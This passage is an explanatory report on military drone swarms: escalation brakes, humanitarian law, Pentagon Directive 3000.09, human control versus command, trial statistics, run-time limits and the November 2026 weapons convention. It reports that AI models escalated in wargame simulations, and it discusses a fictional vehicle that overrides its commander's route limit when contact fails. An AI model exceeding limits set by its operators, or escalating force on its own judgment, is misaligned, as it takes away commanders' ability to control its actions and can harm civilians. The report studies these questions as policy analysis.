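A force threshold lets software act alone up to a set level of force and requires a person's approval above it. A delay makes the software wait before each response. The table applies both measures to the example with ten-second exchanges and a five-minute human response. The threshold is twice the initial level of force, and the delay adds one minute to each software response.

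| Brake | Force after five minutes if one side uses it | If both sides use it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 237 times the first level | 237 times |
| Threshold | 2.4 times | 2 times |
| Delay | 3–3.6 times | 2.1 times |

One side can get most of the benefit of a threshold by adopting it alone. If A never exceeds twice the first level, B answers with at most 1.2 times that, or 2.4, and the growth stops. A force therefore has good reason to install a threshold even without an agreement. But this works only if B does no more than react to A's actions. An opponent that wants to win can treat the threshold as permission to go further, and one that does not wait its turn can attack repeatedly during the delay.

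The simulations provide some evidence of this danger. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, because its opponents learned to expect restraint and escalated. In the RAND game, Japan and the United States lost the initiative because they were cautious. These results show why a commander might fear that restraint will fail in war, but they do not prove that it does, because Payne's rules rewarded escalation and the RAND game was only exploratory.

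That fear can make both sides release brakes that both want to keep. Suppose each side loses nothing if both keep them, 10 if it alone releases them, 50 if both do, and 80 if only the other side does. Each does best to keep its brakes if it is sure the other will too. But once a side thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the other will release them, it expects to lose less by releasing its own. The figures are invented, but they show that moderate distrust can be enough to make both sides release their brakes, even when neither wants an unrestrained fight.

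Governments can also make threats by loosening the controls that slow their systems down. Players in a RAND wargame changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve. A government could do the same by announcing that its software no longer needs approval to strike back. The other side may then follow, leaving both with faster systems when they most need time.

Hotlines are too slow to interrupt a machine-speed exchange. If leaders take five minutes to reach each other, 30 exchanges will have taken place in the fast example. A hotline becomes useful once a threshold or delay has stopped the machines, because one side can then explain that an attack was an accident. The other side still has to believe the explanation, and Payne's games suggest that a leader may have reasons to lie. Records from the machine that misfired could make it more credible, if the two sides had agreed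 beforehand what they would share.

States could reduce distrust by agreeing limits on their automated systems, separately from any wider treaty on autonomous weapons. Limits on software are hard to verify. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation points out that many autonomous systems have no physical form, which makes arms control much harder than for nuclear weapons. An inspector can count missile launchers, but an operator can change a system's response delay from one minute to zero soon after the inspector leaves. Limits on visible behaviour are easier to check. Two navies could agree to keep uncrewed vessels a set distance apart, and each could measure that distance with its own radar. They could also agree to let defensive systems intercept attacks at once but require a person to approve any strike on the launcher, though neither navy could tell from outside whether a person or a program had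 ordered the other's strike.

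## Legal and technical requirements for human control

The law holds people responsible for a strike even when outsiders cannot tell whether a person or a program ordered it. International humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight, has no special rule for swarms. It requires judgments about each attack, but does not require a person to approve every shot. A swarm makes those judgments harder because, once launched, it may choose when, where and with which machine to act.

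### What the law asks of an attacker

The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The principle of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm attackers expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The rules on precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to check what they are attacking, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. Article 36 requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts many of these rules as binding custom and reviews new weapons under its own policy.

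A civilian example shows why human control is harder when the time and place of an action are left open. Suppose the search leader wants a drone to drop a heavy crate of supplies in a meadow, and a live image shows that nobody is there. If walkers arrive at random, once every two hours on average, the chance that somebody has entered the meadow is under 2% after two minutes but about 15% after 20. If the swarm may choose among ten meadows, she has to check all ten, and her first image is already old when she reaches the last. The choice of drone matters much less, unless some drones have worse cameras or heavier crates.

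Legal advisers ordinarily clear an attack before launch, and the operator of a single drone or aircraft checks again just before engaging. Verbruggen (2019) argues in *The Question of Swarms Control* that the second check is harder with a swarm, because messages arrive late, bandwidth is limited and small drones carry simple sensors. If the swarm works out its own strategy, nobody can guarantee beforehand that the strategy will be lawful. Her concern about distinction is that drones that crash with explosives on board can kill civilians who find them after an attack. Identifying valid targets is probably a bigger problem, since even Swarmer does not yet trust its software to do this.

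A swarm could also make some precautions easier. Its cameras can view a place from several sides, and a force can more easily wait when no crew is at risk. But commanders who want speed may not give the swarm time to look again.

Article 36 reviews are a weak safeguard where states don't carry them out properly. Verbruggen reported in 2019 that many states lacked adequate procedures, and that when several EU countries developed a weapon together, it was unclear whether each of them reviewed it.

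### Which decisions can stay with a person

A person can make the decisions that matter most legally and leave the rest to the swarm. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) describe an operator who picks a target and authorises the whole group to engage it. The swarm then chooses which member will attack, based on distance and payload. They also describe looser arrangements, which leave the person with less to check before launch.

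| The person chooses | The swarm chooses | What the person can check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A target | Which member goes, and by what route | The target and its surroundings |
| A "box", meaning an area and a period | What to respond to inside the box | Who and what is likely to be in the box |
| A behaviour from a library | Where and when to apply it | How the behaviour worked in tests |
| A goal | The tasks, their order and the methods | Little beyond the goal itself |

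The "box" comes from the Perdix trial. The US Air Force asked for a flight plan for each of the 103 drones, but the drones worked out their paths in flight, so the planners had to approve a space instead. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that this is not unusual in military practice, since fighter crews already search set areas for targets not yet located. However, a crew can judge what it finds there, whereas if a swarm has a box and no further approval step, the person who drew the box must judge in advance everything that might be inside it. This may be possible for a small box over open sea for ten minutes, but almost certainly not for a large one over a town for a day.

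A swarm's control architecture also affects how well a person can predict its behaviour. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked four architectures on five qualities, including predictability, resilience and how much an operator can still influence the swarm. None was best on all five. As usual, central control was more predictable and decentralised control more resilient, though a library of programmed behaviours does fairly well on both until something happens that it does not cover. The rankings are the researchers' relative judgments, not measurements, but they suggest that a commander should not demand maximum resilience and maximum predictability from the same design.

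A menu of behaviours can also shift decisions from commanders to engineers. Verbruggen compares two American air-defence systems. Commanders using the naval system Aegis write their own rules before each mission for how it may operate, and somebody has to insert a physical key before it can fire. Operators of the land-based Patriot choose between modes that its designers programmed, and have much less room to adapt it. On this view, Aegis carries out the commander's intentions, while Patriot carries out those of its designers. The same applies to a swarm's named plays, so a legal adviser who clears a play needs to know what its designers assumed about the place and the people in it.

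### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023, sets out US policy on autonomous weapons. It applies to weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and to "semi-autonomous" ones such as remotely operated armed drones. The department summarises the standard as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows the level to vary with the circumstances. The directive doesn't require a human in the loop.

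The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires verification and realistic trials to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against opponents who adapt. They must also show that it will complete its engagements within a period, an area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A swarm that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it must end the engagement.

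Scharre (2023) explains in his notes on the revision that the area limit was new, as the 2012 version limited only time. He also notes that the old text required testers to "ensure" these results, so "sufficient confidence" is a softer requirement. The new wording is at least more realistic, because no test programme can ensure how a weapon will behave. But the clause on time and area sets no maximum for either. A commander can satisfy it whether they intend a swarm to operate across a whole province for a day or in a single valley for ten minutes, although the law of war still applies in both cases.

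The directive also provides for senior officials to review autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and not radically different from the old one. It also cited the Congressional Research Service, which in 2019 knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. Human Rights Watch reported that when campaigners asked about this in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review is a strict test or a procedure that developers seldom have to face. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the revision, which added a flowchart and a working group, would help developers through the process without imposing major new limits.

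Pressure on such procedures grew in 2026. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that a memo Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. Because the directive is departmental policy, the memo's wording could allow the board to waive any part of it that no law also requires. This is an interpretation of the memo, not evidence that anyone has waived a weapons review. The memo also stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Congress had already set a partial limit in a December 2025 law, which requires the Pentagon to set up a team to develop standards and test procedures for AI models, and the board can't waive that requirement because it is statutory.

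### Control or command

Campaigners and many governments want a stronger standard than "appropriate" judgment, usually called "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues find four elements that recur in definitions of it: training and clear information for operators, a way to intervene and enough time to use it, a predictable and well-tested system, and someone who is accountable throughout the system's life.

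The phrase "meaningful human control" has broad appeal, partly because people interpret it differently. Verbruggen found that scholars used it for a person's place in or on the loop, the stages at which a person can intervene, a means of keeping people legally responsible, and a design principle. A treaty that required "meaningful" control without defining it would leave each state to apply its own interpretation. Hepworth and colleagues object on practical grounds that direct supervision needs a radio link that an enemy will try to cut, and that it gives up much of the speed for which a force bought the machines.

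The proposed alternative, "meaningful human command", extends mission command to machines. The commander sets the purpose and limits, and the machine works out the rest. It may also divide the mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. Under this proposal, the military unit as a whole, with its training and chain of command, provides accountability.

Their fictional example shows both the appeal of the idea and its weakness. An uncrewed ground vehicle is taking an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander has told it to report back with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour at once. The commander approves on learning of the detour.

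On a 40-minute journey, the vehicle would have exceeded its limit by 48 seconds. Waiting might have killed the soldier, so most people would want it to go. But the software was able to override the limit when nobody could enforce it, by putting the purpose of the order above its terms. Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well. In an armed system, the same behaviour would conflict with the Pentagon's rule that a weapon unable to stay within its limits must stop or request human input. The commander could have avoided the problem by adding one sentence to the order, such as "if you lose contact, you may add up to 10%".

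Hepworth and colleagues aim to shape a machine's decisions through constraints and preferences, without trying to predict its actions, which they think may not always be possible. This raises a further objection under the law, because a commander has to estimate the expected civilian harm before an attack, and that requires some prediction of what the machine will do. Holding the unit accountable could also leave no individual feeling responsible. Verbruggen notes that the opposite injustice is possible under the control model, because an operator may have to answer for a weapon that nobody in that position could fully control.

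*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI in general rather than weapons, defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires someone who can change the goals, parts whose goals are compatible, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The definition partly supports the command model, since a person can be in control without directing every action. But stating an intention supplies only the goal, and a commander who cannot find out what the swarm is doing or give it a new goal has lost some control, however clear the original order was.

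In practice, both models need tested machines, trained people and limits that hold when the communications link fails. They differ most over whether a person must be able to intervene during the mission. Command with firm limits is probably enough for a swarm that photographs a valley, but the ability to intervene seems hard to give up when a swarm may use force near civilians, because the facts that made the attack lawful can change while the swarm is on its way.

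### What 300 trials without a failure show

Either model requires evidence of what the swarm will do, and trials provide less of it than people tend to expect. If a swarm fails in 1% of its missions, its chance of completing 300 trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 clean trials, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At that rate, a force that flew 10,000 missions a year would have about 100 failures.

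As a rule of thumb, if a system completes a series of trials without failure, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of trials. A limit of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 trials without failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Flying 100 drones together does not count as 100 independent trials, because the drones share software, weather and messages.

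The figure also holds only for the conditions of the trials. Group behaviour can change with terrain, opponent and the number of drones, as when too much heat on the map made the wargame's drones wander. Suppose testers want to cover three swarm sizes, four kinds of terrain and five opposing tactics. Running 300 trials of each of the 60 combinations would take almost five years at ten trials a day. If they instead spread 300 trials evenly, each combination gets five, and five trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 45%.

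Strictly speaking, the trial count restarts whenever developers change the software. Under the January memo, the newest AI models should be in use within 30 days of their public release. If that deadline applied to a model that directs a swarm, testers would have to fly 100 trials a day to reach 3,000 in time.

Test results don't transfer easily between organisations. Courtney reports that each US armed service decides how many trials are enough, which statistical methods are acceptable and which hostile scenarios a system must face. If the Air Force certifies a program that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy does not have to look at the evidence before it tests a version for ships' turbines. A common format for evidence would save repeated work, although a swarm tested over desert would still need new trials at sea.

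### Simulation, proof and limits in flight

Simulation can cover the 60 combinations cheaply and is good at finding failures, but it is much weaker as proof that none remain. A million runs without a failure put the failure rate below about three in a million, but only in the simulated world. If one real mission in 50 meets a kind of radio interference that the simulation leaves out, the million runs provide no evidence about those missions. Testers get more from simulation if they use it to find the worst cases and then test those in real flights.

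Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a given property in every situation its model allows, including ones that no tester thought of. This is difficult for swarms because the number of situations multiplies with each drone added. If one drone can be in ten different states, nine drones have a billion combinations, and 20 have 10²⁰. Verbruggen reported in 2019 that engineers seldom used formal methods for swarms, and that proving each robot correct doesn't prove that the group will behave as intended. Mathematical models of whole groups often failed in practice because real robots act at different times, include deliberate randomness and don't know the state of the entire swarm. She did not think the problem was insoluble.

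Some properties of a swarm can be verified by checking each drone separately, because the group has them whenever every member does. If engineers prove that no drone will accept a search cell outside an assigned valley, no combination of drones can send one there. Engineers cannot verify in the same way that the swarm will search the whole valley, because that depends on messages, losses and how the drones share the work. Designers can therefore put the most important limits into rules that each drone can follow by itself. The proof still relies on its assumptions, including accurate position data. A drone with a false position may leave the valley because its software calculates, correctly from that position, that it is still inside.

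A run-time limit is a rule that a small, separate program enforces during the mission. The program checks each movement before the drone makes it and overrides the main software if the movement would break the limit. Suppose a drone flying at 8 metres per second needs 8 metres to stop. If the program checks once a second, the drone may cover another 8 metres before the check, and its position estimate may be wrong by 10 metres. The program should therefore order the drone to stop when its estimated position is 26 metres from the boundary. Engineers can test this small program or prove it correct much more easily than the planning software, and it works even if the swarm does something nobody predicted.

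Limits on a group's total actions are harder to enforce, because a drone that has lost contact gets no updates on what the others have done. Designers can solve this by assigning permissions before launch. If the swarm may drop only two crates, two drones receive one permission each and the others receive none, so the total cannot exceed two even when the network splits. However, a permission is lost if the drone holding it crashes.

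Run-time limits work for time, area, speed and number, which machines can measure, but not for proportionality, because no sensor measures whether harm would be excessive. They can still keep a person's judgment valid for longer by stopping the swarm before it reaches a place or time that the person did not consider. The limits in Directive 3000.09 are useful for the same reason, if commanders set them tightly.

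### The weapons convention in November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In 2019 they agreed 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The principles were vague about people's role. HCSS's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) notes that they refer to the quality of "human-machine interaction". According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, some states took this to mean direct control at all times, while others thought that design and settings before launch could be enough. The convention's expert group has since adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth and colleagues report, but the context is still open to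 dispute.

The convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The instrument could be a binding protocol, but the mandate does not guarantee one, and the conference did not start negotiations on a binding treaty. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

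About 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Afghan news agency Khaama Press. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a text to prohibit or restrict these weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the proposal. Verbruggen records that the United States and Russia had earlier objected to building the talks around meaningful human control, which Russia considered politicising and the United States divisive.

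The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a binding instrument that would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restrict all others. It also noted that 163 states had supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee the month before that called for negotiations on an instrument.

For swarms, a ban on unpredictable weapons would matter most, but it would be difficult to write. Nobody can predict the path of each drone in a decentralised group, though it may still be possible to predict that every drone will stay inside a set area and stop after ten minutes. A ban on unpredictable paths would rule out nearly every armed swarm, while under a ban on unpredictable effects alone, much would depend on how many trials a state had to show and under what conditions.

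Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That would remove the veto, but neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties, and they might well stay out of this one. Within the convention, the experts' two-year period ends in late 2028, about a year after the deadline for the Pentagon's new drone command to begin work.
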